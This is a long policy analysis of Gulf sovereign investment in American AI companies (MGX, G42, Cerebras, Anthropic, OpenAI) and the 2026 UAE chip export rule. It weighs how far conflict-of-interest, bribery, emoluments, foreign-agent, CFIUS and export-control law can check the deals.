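| GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker | Mubadala | Since 2009 | About four-fifths of the shares in early 2025 |
| Cerebras, an AI chip company | G42 | Agreement in 2024, security clearance in 2025 | $335 million |
| Aligned Data Centers | MGX and partners | Agreement in 2025, since completed | About $40 billion for the whole company |

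The whole-round figures include every investor's money, and MGX and QIA have seldom published their own shares. MGX clearly takes part in the biggest deals, though. Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) reports that AI companies raised $416.6 billion in the first half of 2026. The four rounds MGX joined in that period raised $237 billion, or 57 percent of the total.

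An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the firm's Anthropic shares had gained about $20 billion at the closing price of $97.17 on November 19, 2026, the day of Anthropic's stock market debut (Varghese, 2026, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*). MGX must therefore own at least 206 million shares. A $20 billion stake would be about 2 percent of Anthropic at its May valuation of $965 billion, so MGX probably owns a few percent at most.

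That is still more than news reports before the debut implied. In February, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was discussing an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. Even a $900 million investment at that round's $380 billion valuation would probably have gained only a few billion. MGX must have bought much more at other times, or much earlier. Its founding partner Mubadala bought about $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX in 2024, when Anthropic was worth less than $20 billion. If MGX later took over those shares, they would explain most of the gain.

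MGX also manages money for outside investors, including pension funds. Its first fund closed in July 2026 with $49 billion and had already invested in 14 companies. Abu Dhabi had never before raised outside money on this scale, according to *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026). The outside investors also gain when BIS favors MGX, and the money they put into American companies through the fund is not Emirati investment.

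Microsoft's $1.5 billion stake in G42 runs the other way, and gives an American company a financial reason to want G42 to get chips.

### What the trillion-dollar pledges contain

In March 2025, after Sheikh Tahnoon visited Washington, the White House announced that the UAE would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Saudi Arabia promised $600 billion that May and raised the figure to almost $1 trillion in November. The White House also announced an "economic exchange" with Qatar worth at least $1.2 trillion. The three totals come to about $3.6 trillion, more than the known assets of the three countries' sovereign wealth funds.

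Some of these deals are purchases of American goods. The Saudi list included $142 billion of American weapons, and the Qatari one included up to 210 Boeing aircraft for Qatar Airways. Such orders help American manufacturers but give the buyer no stake in the American economy. The $200 billion of Emirati deals announced in May 2025 even included $60 billion of oil and gas projects that American companies would work on in Abu Dhabi.

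The UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge is the one most closely tied to chips. It comes to $140 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the country's GDP. The several projects the White House named when it announced the pledge varied widely in how new and how firm they were.

| Project | Size | Status in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Infrastructure Partnership (MGX, BlackRock, Microsoft and others) | Up to $100 billion, including debt | Already planned: the partners had announced it in September 2024 |
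| Stake in a gas export terminal in Texas | 11.7 percent of the first phase | Already planned: Abu Dhabi's national oil company had agreed to it in May 2024 |
| Power plants, with the American firm Energy Capital Partners | $25 billion, of which $5 billion at first | New that week |
| Aluminum smelter | $4 billion | An intention, followed in May 2025 by a memorandum with the state of Oklahoma |

The three projects with a published price total $129 billion, or 9 percent of the pledge, even counting all the money from BlackRock, Microsoft, lenders and other partners as Emirati. Almost four-fifths of that total is for a partnership that the companies announced while Joe Biden was president.

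The UAE has until 2035 to reach its $1.4 trillion target, so a slow start does not mean it will miss it. But neither government has explained what counts toward the total. If the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority sells $50 billion of American shares in a year and buys $50 billion of others, its gross purchases are $50 billion, but its net investment is zero. Because the fund is so large, Abu Dhabi could probably make $1.4 trillion in purchases without adding much to what it already owns in the United States.

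### Can anyone check the matching promise?

In the May 2025 agreement, the UAE makes a narrower promise to match its own data centers with ones in the United States that are at least as large and powerful. Outsiders could check this in principle, because data centers need permits and grid connections and are visible in satellite photographs. But they would need a list of the projects that count, and the governments have not published one.

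The purchase of Aligned shows how much the UAE's matching total depends on whether acquisitions count. MGX and its partners bought the company, which has more than 5 gigawatts of operating and planned data centers in the United States and Latin America. If buying existing and planned data centers counts, the UAE has already matched most of the full Abu Dhabi campus, though it has finished 4 percent of the campus itself. But the money went to Aligned's previous owners, led by the Australian firm Macquarie, and the purchase added no capacity.

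A stricter rule would count only the $5 billion that, according to Varghese, the buyers committed to expanding Aligned. Some of that money comes from MGX's partners. At Jensen Huang's price per gigawatt, $5 billion would pay for 83 to 100 megawatts, about half the first stage of Stargate UAE. Without the Nvidia equipment, which accounts for about $35 billion of each gigawatt, it would pay for 200 to 330 megawatts. The larger figure may be fairer to the UAE because Aligned's customers usually bring their own servers. But a building without chips has no computing power, so it would not meet the "as powerful as" standard.

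In January 2025, four months before the matching promise, MGX became one of the first equity investors in the original Stargate project in the United States. Counting that investment toward the promise would reward the UAE for something it had already decided to do.

A useful public record would list each project's operating power capacity, the number of chips installed, the Emirati money spent and the date of the decision. BIS did not make G42's licensing exemption depend on progress with the matching projects.

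### How a shareholder can influence a company

An early investor in a start-up often negotiates special rights, such as a board seat, private financial information, a veto over some decisions or priority in buying shares sold later. These rights usually end when the company lists on a stock exchange.

Ordinary shares would not have given MGX control of Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders holds a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and an independent trust elects a majority of the directors.

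An investor can also matter because the company expects to need it again. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a commentary on the filing, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, but had promised to spend about $800 billion on compute. Much of that will have to come from revenue or new investors. The listing makes any single fund easier to replace, since investors ordered close to seven times the shares on offer, according to Gulf News. MGX added to its stake in the offering, but Anthropic could have sold those shares to someone else.

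OpenAI has more to lose by annoying Abu Dhabi. MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round, which was MGX's fifth follow-on investment in the company, according to Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026). There is no public evidence that MGX has asked OpenAI to lobby for chip exports, and MGX has little need to ask, because OpenAI cannot run its part of Stargate UAE without the chips.

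BIS's July 2026 list suggests that building in the Gulf matters more than taking its money. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* describes how BIS approved the list's eight American companies for their operations and data center projects in the UAE. MGX is a major backer of only two of them, OpenAI and xAI. A company with a half-finished data center in Abu Dhabi loses money if the licenses stop, while one that has only sold shares to MGX keeps the cash and can build elsewhere. Lobbying disclosures would show more if they separated these two groups.

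### Anthropic's debate over Gulf money

Anthropic is a useful test because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put his concerns about Gulf investors in writing before the company took their money. Anthropic turned down Saudi money in 2024 on national security grounds. In July 2025, Wired obtained a message in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar.

Amodei was open to Gulf investment because he estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and thought it would be substantially harder to stay at the frontier without that money, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He admitted that the investments would enrich dictators and wrote that he was "not thrilled about it". To limit the damage, he planned to accept only "purely financial" investment, as quoted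 in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025).

Amodei also thought a purely financial investor could gain influence. The "implicit promise of investing in future rounds" could give Gulf governments "some soft power", he wrote in a passage quoted by American Bazaar. That would make it a little harder to refuse other things they might later want, apparently including large data centers in the region, which worried him more than the investment did. He doubted that Anthropic could raise the largest possible sums without agreeing to some of those things, so he proposed that it take what it could get without agreeing, "and then hold firm if they ask".

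About six weeks later, Anthropic named QIA as a "significant" investor in a $13 billion round, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) reported. QIA joined the next two rounds, according to Zawya. MGX co-led the February 2026 round and was one of many investors in the next one, in May.

The public record does not show whether a Gulf investor has asked Anthropic for anything else. BIS did not include Anthropic on its July 2026 list, which suggests that the company had no large data center project in the UAE at the time. Amodei appears to have kept his position on such projects, or nobody pressed him to change it.

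The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) describes a subtler effect of Gulf investment. In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper urging democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI. The paper focused on China and left out the UAE, an absolute monarchy whose rulers own part of Anthropic. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that the investment made Anthropic's position look cynical, although he generally agreed with its calls for export controls. Anthropic declined to comment.

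The omission fits Amodei's prediction about soft power, but China is also the only country close to the United States in AI, so a paper on this subject would focus on China whoever had invested in Anthropic. It is more useful to compare Anthropic's public positions before and after it took money from QIA. In April 2025, before that investment, it publicly supported the Diffusion Rule and wanted to reduce the number of chips that middle-tier countries, including all three Gulf buyers, could import without a license. If it has been equally outspoken about the larger Gulf sales since then, the investment did not silence it.

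### Cerebras and the security review

Cerebras, a California company that makes very large AI chips, depended on Gulf money far more than Anthropic ever has. In 2022 it had revenue of $24.6 million, lost $177.7 million and was laying off staff. G42 then became its main customer. Al Bayan reconstructed the relationship from the company's filings with American regulators:

- In 2023 G42 supplied $65.1 million of Cerebras's revenue, or 83 percent.
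- In spring 2024 G42 agreed to order at least $300 million of products and services, then paid the $300 million in advance.
- In May 2024 G42 committed to buy about $1.43 billion of systems by the end of 2025, or to find others who would. That was 18 times Cerebras's 2023 revenue.
- G42 also agreed to buy about 22.9 million Cerebras shares at $14.66 each, for $335 million.

The advance payment alone would have covered almost two years of Cerebras's cash use at its 2022 rate. Abu Dhabi's state AI university took on $350 million of the $1.43 billion commitment, so counting only G42's own purchases understates how much Cerebras depended on one government.

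The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviewed G42's purchase of Cerebras shares because of G42's past ties to China. Cerebras filed to go public in September 2024 but could not list while the review continued. The companies changed the deal so that G42 would get only nonvoting shares, and CFIUS cleared it on March 31, 2025. Cerebras listed in May 2026.

CFIUS was reviewing G42's investment in Cerebras, which was the weakest tie between the two companies. G42's $335 million in nonvoting shares gave it little say, but it was also the customer responsible for 83 percent of Cerebras's revenue and could have ruined the company by going elsewhere. CFIUS examines foreign investments, which do not include a customer's orders, and changing the voting rights did not reduce Cerebras's dependence on G42 as a customer.

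According to Senate Banking Democrats, Cerebras has expanded to the UAE since the clearance, hiring engineers and planning a supercomputer in Abu Dhabi. G42's money therefore helped bring chip expertise as well as equipment to Abu Dhabi, and it helped an American company survive in a market that Nvidia dominates. Jacob Helberg of the State Department told members of Congress that the Emiratis had brought Cerebras back almost from the dead. By January 2026 Cerebras had other options, since OpenAI had agreed to buy more than $10 billion of computing from it.

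### The fast track for foreign investors

Emirati officials had long wanted CFIUS to work faster. On May 8, 2025, the Treasury Department, which chairs the committee, announced a pilot program for known investors. Under the program, an investor gives the committee information about its ownership and its ties to other countries before it proposes a deal, so officials do not have to start each review from nothing.

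Senate Banking Democrats point out that the announcement came less than a week after World Liberty said MGX would use its stablecoin to pay Binance. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because President Trump had already promised a fast track for investors from allied countries in a memorandum of February 21, 2025. The memorandum came after the Aryam purchase, but the policy was also open to other countries and had support from businesses frustrated by CFIUS delays.

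The memorandum also said that investors would get easier access as they showed their distance from China. If strictly enforced, this condition could make Emirati funds choose between Chinese and American technology. It would be hard to enforce in Abu Dhabi, where one state-backed firm can sell its Chinese holdings to another, as G42 reportedly did to Lunate. A review of MGX alone would miss such a sale, so the committee would have to review the emirate's funds together.

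A fast security review helps an investor, because a start-up raising money may not wait three months for one when another fund can pay next week. The risk for the public is that officials look closely at an investor once and then too lightly at what it buys. The Cerebras review took longer than the company wanted, but it changed the terms.

### Does the money give Washington a hold over the Gulf?

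Gulf investment can also make the investor dependent on the United States. Washington can freeze assets held in America, and Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022. CFIUS can also order a foreign owner to sell an American business if it finds a security risk in a deal it has not already cleared. An emirate with hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States therefore has a strong reason not to let G42's chips reach China.

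The strength of this hold depends on what the investor owns. Mubadala has owned most of GlobalFoundries since the company's creation in 2009, and it cannot move the factories in New York and Vermont. According to *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries to run two chip plants under $21bn US-Japan deal* (Fitzgerald, 2026), the US government is taking an additional 4 percent stake in the company, which is due to run two plants under the deal. Washington is thus both a shareholder in GlobalFoundries and its regulator. MGX can sell its Anthropic shares much more easily now that Anthropic is listed, though it may have to wait for a temporary ban on sales by early investors to end.

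The threat to freeze assets is also hard to use against a friendly government that hosts American troops. No president would want to seize its property over a few hundred missing chips, and Abu Dhabi knows this. The UAE can pressure Washington more easily, because it only has to invest less. It can also invest elsewhere. For example, MGX, the French state bank Bpifrance and the French AI company Mistral plan to build up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity in France.

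American AI companies can replace Gulf capital more easily than Gulf states can replace American chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly used this advantage in 2025 to press the UAE on its promised investments. BIS gave up much of that advantage in July 2026, at least until G42's approval expires in April 2027.

The American government and American companies may also have different amounts of leverage over Gulf states. Washington could have strong leverage over Abu Dhabi while Abu Dhabi has strong leverage over OpenAI, which in turn lobbies Washington. Future events could show which of these relationships matters most.

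| Event | Sign that Gulf investors have the leverage | Sign that Washington has it |
|---|---|---|
| G42's approval expires in April 2027 | BIS renews it although G42 has not become American | BIS lets it lapse, and Emirati investment continues |
| The UAE falls behind on matching data centers | Chip shipments continue at the same pace | BIS slows approvals until the projects catch up |
| An American company takes Gulf money | It starts to lobby for Gulf exports | Its position on exports does not change |
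| A company refuses to build in the Gulf | Its Gulf shareholders skip the next share sale | They invest anyway |

Only the first of these has a date. A renewal would be hard to interpret if G42 had sold a majority to an American fund that depends on Abu Dhabi's money. The second would be the easiest to judge, but only if the two governments published which data centers they are counting.

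## The legal checks that apply and where they stop

American law has several rules meant to keep private and foreign money from influencing federal decisions. Some don't bind the president, and others matter only if someone can prove that money was given in exchange for a decision. The Justice Department, whose leaders the president can fire, enforces three of the six rules in the table.

| Check | What it forbids | Does it bind the president? | Who can enforce it |
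|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict-of-interest statute | Working on a matter that affects one's own finances | No | Justice Department |
| Bribery statute | Taking something of value in return for an official act | Yes, but he is hard to prosecute | Justice Department |
| Foreign Emoluments Clause | Accepting payments from a foreign state without Congress's consent | Yes, on the usual reading | Congress, and courts if someone has the right to sue |
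| Foreign Agents Registration Act | Unregistered political work for a foreign principal | It covers agents, not presidents | Justice Department |
| Foreign investment review | Deals that threaten national security | It covers investors | A committee led by the Treasury, and the president |
| Export Control Reform Act | Charging a fee for a license | It binds the officials who handle licenses | Courts, in rare cases |

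### Conflicts of interest and waivers

Section 208 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime for executive branch employees to take a substantial part in a particular matter that affects their own finances or those of a spouse, minor child or outside employer. Willful violations carry up to five years in prison. Congress exempted the president, who cannot pass a decision to a colleague the way an assistant secretary can. President Trump could therefore approve chip exports to a business partner without breaking this law.

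Unlike President Trump, his Middle East envoy Steve Witkoff is subject to the criminal conflict-of-interest statute. Witkoff still owned part of World Liberty in 2025, when he reportedly pushed colleagues to finish the UAE chip agreement. To convict him, prosecutors would have to prove that more chips for G42 would directly and predictably affect his finances. Critics worry that Sheikh Tahnoon would reward Witkoff out of gratitude, but a court would probably find that too speculative. The statute is easier to apply to an official who owns Nvidia shares than to one whose investor wants a favor.

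Under the criminal conflict-of-interest law, Witkoff's stake stopped counting as his when he sold it to his sons in January 2026, because they are adults. A separate ethics regulation on impartiality can cover relatives' businesses, but an official who breaks it risks discipline, not prison.

The official who appoints an employee can waive section 208 after deciding that the person's holdings are unlikely to affect their work. The White House granted David Sacks, its AI and crypto adviser, a waiver on March 5, 2025. According to The Lever, it covered "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". This let Sacks work on rules for the whole crypto industry, but it did not cover a deal with one named company. A second waiver covered his AI investments. It is probably the one dated March 31, though *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*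 puts it in June.

Weiss (2025) reported in *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* that Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, had already sold more than $200 million of crypto holdings. They kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to The Public's Radio. Kathleen Clark, an expert on government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told the station that Sacks's waivers were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous, objective analysis. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee complained that nobody outside the government could check the waiver's claims because Sacks's financial disclosure was not public.

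The White House says Sacks had no financial interest in the chip deal. If so, he needed no waiver to work on it. His job was supposed to be part-time, limited to 130 days a year. Senator Warren's office (2025) calculated that he would have reached the limit on July 25, 2025 if he had worked every business day. He stayed until March 2026, and whether he exceeded the limit depends on how many days he worked.

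The Office of Government Ethics can advise against a waiver but cannot veto one, and Trump fired its director a month before the first Sacks waiver. Ethics arrangements at the president's family business, the Trump Organization, are voluntary. The company hired William Burck as an outside ethics adviser, then fired him in 2025 because he was also representing Harvard against the administration. By April 2026 he was defending World Liberty in court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Fired by Trumps for Harvard Work Is Again Helping Family* (2026).

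### Bribery after two Supreme Court decisions

Federal bribery law covers money that goes to someone else, such as an official's son. Prosecutors must show that the official accepted the money, or agreed to accept it, in return for being influenced in an "official act".

The Supreme Court narrowed the term "official act" in *McDonnell v. United States* (2016). Bob McDonnell, a former governor of Virginia, and his wife had accepted more than $175,000 in gifts and loans from a businessman who wanted state universities to study his dietary supplement. The justices unanimously threw out McDonnell's conviction, holding that arranging a meeting or hosting an event is not by itself an official act. An official act is a decision on a specific matter before the government, or pressure on another official to make one.

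This matters less for chips than for most favors. Approving 35,000 chips for G42 is clearly an official act, and pressing colleagues to complete the UAE agreement could be one, but inviting Sheikh Tahnoon to dinner at the White House is not. It would be harder to prove that anyone agreed to exchange the decision for money.

*Trump v. United States* (2024) gave former presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. Congress created the export licensing power by statute, so presumptive immunity probably applies to its use, though the president's lawyers could argue that a chip agreement is diplomacy and deserves more protection.

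In a footnote on bribery, the court said prosecutors can use public records to show that a president took an action, and can show what he received for it. They cannot use his advisers' testimony or private records to examine why he took it. At a trial of Trump, the Aryam contract could be evidence, but Sacks probably could not testify about the meetings in which officials argued over the chips. Congress could still question Sacks about those meetings.

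Justice Department policy also forbids charging a sitting president. Witkoff and the president's sons have no immunity, but the president can pardon them. The usual time limit for charging federal crimes is five years, so prosecutors under the next president, who takes office in January 2029, would have about a year to act on conduct from January 2025.

The case has reached prosecutors at least once, in a letter from Representative Ro Khanna to Benjamin Wallace, the US attorney in Delaware. The letter, published by Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, is more cautious than a typical criminal referral. Khanna named no criminal statute and wrote that the Constitution's ban on foreign payments "certainly may speak directly" to the facts. Wallace's office has announced no charges.

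### Is Sheikh Tahnoon's company a foreign state?

The Foreign Emoluments Clause bars federal officeholders from accepting a present, payment, office or title "from any King, Prince, or foreign State" unless Congress consents. Congress has not consented to any payment from Sheikh Tahnoon's companies. Whether its consent was required depends on who paid, when they paid and what counts as an emolument.

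The Justice Department's lawyers have long treated organizations that a foreign government controls as part of the foreign state. They consider who runs the organization, where its money comes from and who makes the final decision about the payment. MGX would probably qualify, since its founding partners include a state fund and the UAE's national security adviser chairs it. Aryam is harder to classify. If Sheikh Tahnoon privately invested his own money, he could argue that he was acting like an ambassador who buys an apartment with his savings. That argument fails if the money was Abu Dhabi's. In the eighteenth century "prince" often meant a ruler, and Sheikh Tahnoon is a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, so the word supports the critics' case but doesn't settle the question.

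The dispute over the meaning of "emolument" goes back to Trump's first term. CREW, an ethics watchdog that sued Trump over such payments, defines the term broadly to include any profit, gain or advantage in *Donald Trump's violations of the Constitution's Emoluments Clauses* (2026). The Justice Department argued in 2017 that the clause does not cover routine business with foreign governments, according to Gerstein and Caygle's *Hill Democrats sue Trump over foreign business ties*.

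| Payment | Did a foreign state pay? | Was Trump in office? | Is it an emolument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aryam's first $250 million | Disputed | Unclear: Aryam signed four days before the inauguration | Yes on the broad reading; on the narrow one, it depends on whether the price was fair |
| Aryam's other $250 million, if paid | Disputed | Almost certainly | The same |
| Interest on the $2 billion MGX put into USD1 | Probably | Yes | Yes on the broad reading; on the narrow one, probably not, since MGX paid the normal price |

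The president's financial disclosure covers all of 2025, including the 19 days before he took office on January 20, so it does not show whether the money reached him before or after that date. Bank records would show this. Money that reached him before noon on January 20 counts as a payment to a private citizen, unless he was still owed something afterward in return for what he would do in office.

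### Why the first-term suits produced no ruling

The clause has no penalty and names no one to enforce it, so plaintiffs must first show that they have standing, meaning that the payments harmed them in a way a court can fix. In Trump's first term, CREW and others sued over money that foreign governments spent at his hotels and other properties. The attorneys general of Maryland and the District of Columbia sued separately.

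Nearly 200 Democrats in Congress also sued, arguing that Trump had deprived them of their right to vote on foreign payments (Quinn, *Nearly 200 members of congress to sue Trump over foreign business dealings*). District Judge Emmet Sullivan ruled that they had standing (Constitutional Accountability Center, *Judge says emoluments suit against Trump can proceed*). An appeals court reversed him in 2020, holding that individual members could not sue on behalf of Congress and noting that the plaintiffs were not a majority of either chamber.

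The other suits lasted longer. CREW says appeals courts ruled in its favor twice, but the Supreme Court dismissed the cases as moot in January 2021, days after Trump left office. Four years of litigation had not settled what an emolument is or who can sue over one. CREW estimates that Trump probably benefited from $13.6 million in foreign government payments over his first term. The $187 million that the Journal traced from Aryam to his family is almost 14 times that amount.

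### The pending suit over the Emirati deals

In October 2026, shareholder J. Benjamin Greenberg filed a suit on Circle's behalf that directly concerns the Aryam stake. World Liberty responded that it follows all American laws (Henderson, 2026, *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals*). The suit is only six weeks old. Before considering the payments, the judge will probably have to decide whether Greenberg can bring the suit.

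His best argument for standing is that World Liberty's USD1 competes with Circle's USDC. MGX's explanation may help him, because if the firm really compared several stablecoins before choosing USD1, USDC was probably among them. He would still have to show that Circle would have won the order. He must also justify suing in the company's name, which a shareholder can usually do only if the board has wrongly refused to sue or could not be expected to decide fairly.

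Greenberg is seeking damages for Circle, according to FintecDaily. Unlike the first-term plaintiffs' claims, a claim for damages does not become moot when a president leaves office. But no court has settled whether the clause lets a private company collect damages.

Standing is also an issue in a separate suit over a Florida transaction, brought under the clause that bars presidents from taking payments from American states. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *Sistrunk Seeds v. Trump* reports that the defendants moved to dismiss the suit in August 2026, three months after it began.

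### Foreign agents and foreign investors

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States at a foreign principal's request to register with the Justice Department and disclose what they do. It does not prohibit the work. The Saudi Public Investment Fund's press releases appear in a Justice Department database because of this law.

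Sheikh Tahnoon could ask for chips without a lobbyist, and the other owners of World Liberty are not his agents under the Foreign Agents Registration Act just because they share a company with him or agree with him about chips. Someone would have to have acted at his request or under his direction, and there is no public evidence that anyone did. Even if such evidence appeared, criminal charges might not follow, because Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors in February 2025 to limit charges under the act to conduct resembling traditional espionage.

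The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviewed G42's investment in Cerebras, has no rule requiring review of a deal because an official's family is selling. Aryam's 49 percent stake, with allies of Sheikh Tahnoon on the board, could still count as foreign control of an American business, which would allow CFIUS to review the deal. But most investors can choose whether to notify the committee. The requirement to notify mainly covers companies with sensitive technology, infrastructure or personal data, and World Liberty had little of any of these in January 2025.

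House Democrats asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who chairs CFIUS, to investigate the deal (Gioino, 2026, *'Lawyer up'*). World Liberty is also seeking a national trust bank charter, which gives a Treasury bureau another reason to examine its owners. The bureau has conditionally approved the charter, according to WLFireside. As a bank regulator, it is better placed than CFIUS to ask who is behind Aryam, but the president can remove its head too.

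### The Export Control Reform Act

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president broad power to decide which exports need permission and leaves the details to the Commerce Department. It lists goals, such as protecting national security and keeping American industry strong. But it sets no test that a buyer like G42 must pass, so an official can approve a risky sale without violating the act.

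The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* shows that a 1979 export statute, like the 2018 act, exempted export rules from the usual requirement of public comment. The 1979 statute did express Congress's wish that new controls be open to comment before they took effect, but this applied only to rules that impose controls, so Commerce could still have loosened controls for the UAE without seeking public comment.

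Congress gets advance notice in place of public comment. The U.S. Code requires the president to notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee of proposed changes to the export regulations and explain their "intent and rationale". If the administration complied, both committees heard its reasons for the UAE rule before July 10, 2026. They may have heard nothing about MGX, because BIS put its promise of favorable review in the rule's introduction, not in the regulation. Commerce must also send Congress a report by December 31 each year summarizing that year's regulatory changes and enforcement. This month's report should cover the July rule, but it need not list the licenses BIS approved for G42, since the act requires a summary only of approvals for prohibited parties.

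License files are secret from the public, but the act requires Commerce to give them to a committee with jurisdiction if its chair or senior minority member asks. Warren, the senior Democrat on Senate Banking, therefore has the right to request the file on G42's 35,000 chips, though without a majority she cannot subpoena it if Commerce stalls. Her committee cannot publish confidential material unless the full committee votes that withholding it would be contrary to the national interest.

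The act rules out most court review. According to *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong 2026), judges can still hear a claim that BIS violated the Constitution or a clear, specific prohibition in the statute. Dong notes that plaintiffs in two earlier cases against BIS failed because they could not point to such a prohibition. Someone suing over the UAE rule would have the same problem unless the ban on fees applies.

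### Does the ban on fees cover promised investments?

The U.S. Code bars the government from charging a fee "in connection with" an application for an export license. The ban also covers other requests under the regulations, including a company's request to join the UAE list.

The administration has already tested the ban with sales to China. In August 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips there in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Former officials told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the law seemed to forbid this, while a BIS official said the licenses did not list the payment as a condition. For the more powerful H200, the government's share rose to 25 percent. In January 2026, the administration turned this charge into an import tariff, which Nvidia must pay when the chips enter the United States for testing on their way to China.

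Dong argues that the tariff is still a license fee, since the only chips likely to be subject to it are those going to China. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) finds the question debatable. The phrase "in connection with" in the ban on license fees arguably covers payments collected under a different law. But the tariff could apply to some chips that stay in the United States, and it would not apply to chips made there and sold to China. No court appears to have interpreted the ban.

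The UAE's investment promises are less like a fee. Emirati investors keep the data centers and shares they pay for, none of the money has to go to the Treasury, and the promise came from a government, not from the company applying for a license. The best counterargument is a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held up Nvidia's licenses until the UAE completed its promised investments. If the report is right, the money was connected to the applications, but a judge would still have to stretch the ordinary meaning of "fee" to cover an investment. The ban on fees would be a more serious obstacle if Washington took a share of G42's cloud revenue in return for chips.

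Aryam's payment to the Trump and Witkoff families was not a government fee either. If it was made in exchange for a license, the bribery statute is the law that prohibits it.

Even a strong claim needs a willing plaintiff. The Congressional Research Service notes that chip companies may not want to sue, because winning could cost them their licenses. Two Nvidia shareholders went to a Delaware court in January 2026 over the China arrangement, but they sought company records, not an end to the payments. Dong thinks American customers could sue if the licensed sales delayed their own chips or raised the price. A start-up whose order was delayed because G42's was filled first might try the same argument, but it would have to prove both the delay and that the UAE would not have received the chips without the promised investments.

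### What the midterms change

Congress has so far investigated mostly by letter. Democrats on two committees published staff reports in January and June 2026, and Warren wrote to the Commerce Department in August. The Republicans who run the committees refused to hold the hearings Democrats wanted. None of this forced anyone to hand over a contract or testify under oath.

PBS News' *After taking control of Congress, Democrats vow major probes* (2026) reports that corruption was voters' top concern in the November midterms. From January 2027 the new Democratic majorities can subpoena officials, companies and private individuals. Representative Robert Garcia, who will chair the House Oversight Committee, has said it will examine the family's crypto deals. Gioino expects World Liberty to be investigated first.

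Enforcing a subpoena can take longer than the two years the new House majority is sure of. In April 2019 House Democrats subpoenaed Mazars, Trump's accounting firm, for his financial records. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that courts must weigh Congress's need for a president's personal papers against the burden on him, and the parties settled only in 2022. Republicans took over the House in 2023 and ended the effort. Democrats published their findings in January 2024, almost five years after the subpoena.

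A witness who defies a subpoena can face prosecution for contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to bring the case. A committee can also ask a judge to order compliance, which takes time. Committees may be able to get the license files sooner than the Aryam contract, because the export law already entitles them to the files. BIS has asked for a 147 percent increase in enforcement funding, and lawmakers could withhold the increase until Commerce delivers the files.

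Passing new laws will be harder. Trump has threatened to veto everything a Democratic Congress passes, and Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities to override him. NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026) predicts that few major bills will become law. A resolution to cancel the UAE rule would face the same obstacle. The immunity ruling does not limit the House's power to impeach officials by a simple majority, but removing them takes two-thirds of the Senate.

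The election may matter most for enforcing the emoluments clause. The appeals court rejected the 2017 suit by members of Congress partly because they did not represent either chamber. From January, the House or the Senate could vote to sue in its own name over the Emirati payments. The president's lawyers would probably reply that a chamber can use subpoenas and its control of spending instead of going to court, and no court has ruled on that argument.

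## Safeguards tested against the record

A chip decision is credible if an outsider can check that officials followed criteria they had stated beforehand, and if a rival buyer believes that paying someone could not have changed the result. For example, an executive at Humain might want the license-free access that G42 got in July 2026. The G42 decision was credible if the executive concludes that Humain should hire auditors and turn away Chinese customers, but not if the executive starts looking for a company to invest in that belongs to an official's family.

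A decision's soundness does not determine whether it meets this standard. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 annoyed friendly governments, but anyone could read its ceilings and work out whether an order exceeded them. Today, nobody outside the two governments can do that for G42's orders.

### Rules for officials

The criminal conflict-of-interest law exempts the president, so he would have to sell his businesses voluntarily or under a new law. He could sell them to unrelated buyers within, say, 90 days of taking office and put the money into Treasury bonds or broad index funds. Most modern presidents have used an independent blind trust, according to the Center for American Progress. That is a weaker safeguard because the owner knows what the trust held at the start.

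Buying an official's assets can also be a way to pay him. A rule that let officials sell to anyone at any price would have allowed the sale of 49 percent of World Liberty to Aryam. A better rule would bar buyers who want something from the government, require an independent valuation and apply from election day. It would also have to count a company as the president's while his close relatives control it. Otherwise he could sell to his sons, as Steve Witkoff sold to his own.

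When an official recuses himself over a conflict of interest, someone without one makes the decision. Recusal would have suited Witkoff, since his colleagues could have refused to discuss the UAE chip agreement with him, but it suits a president badly because whoever decides in his place still works for him.

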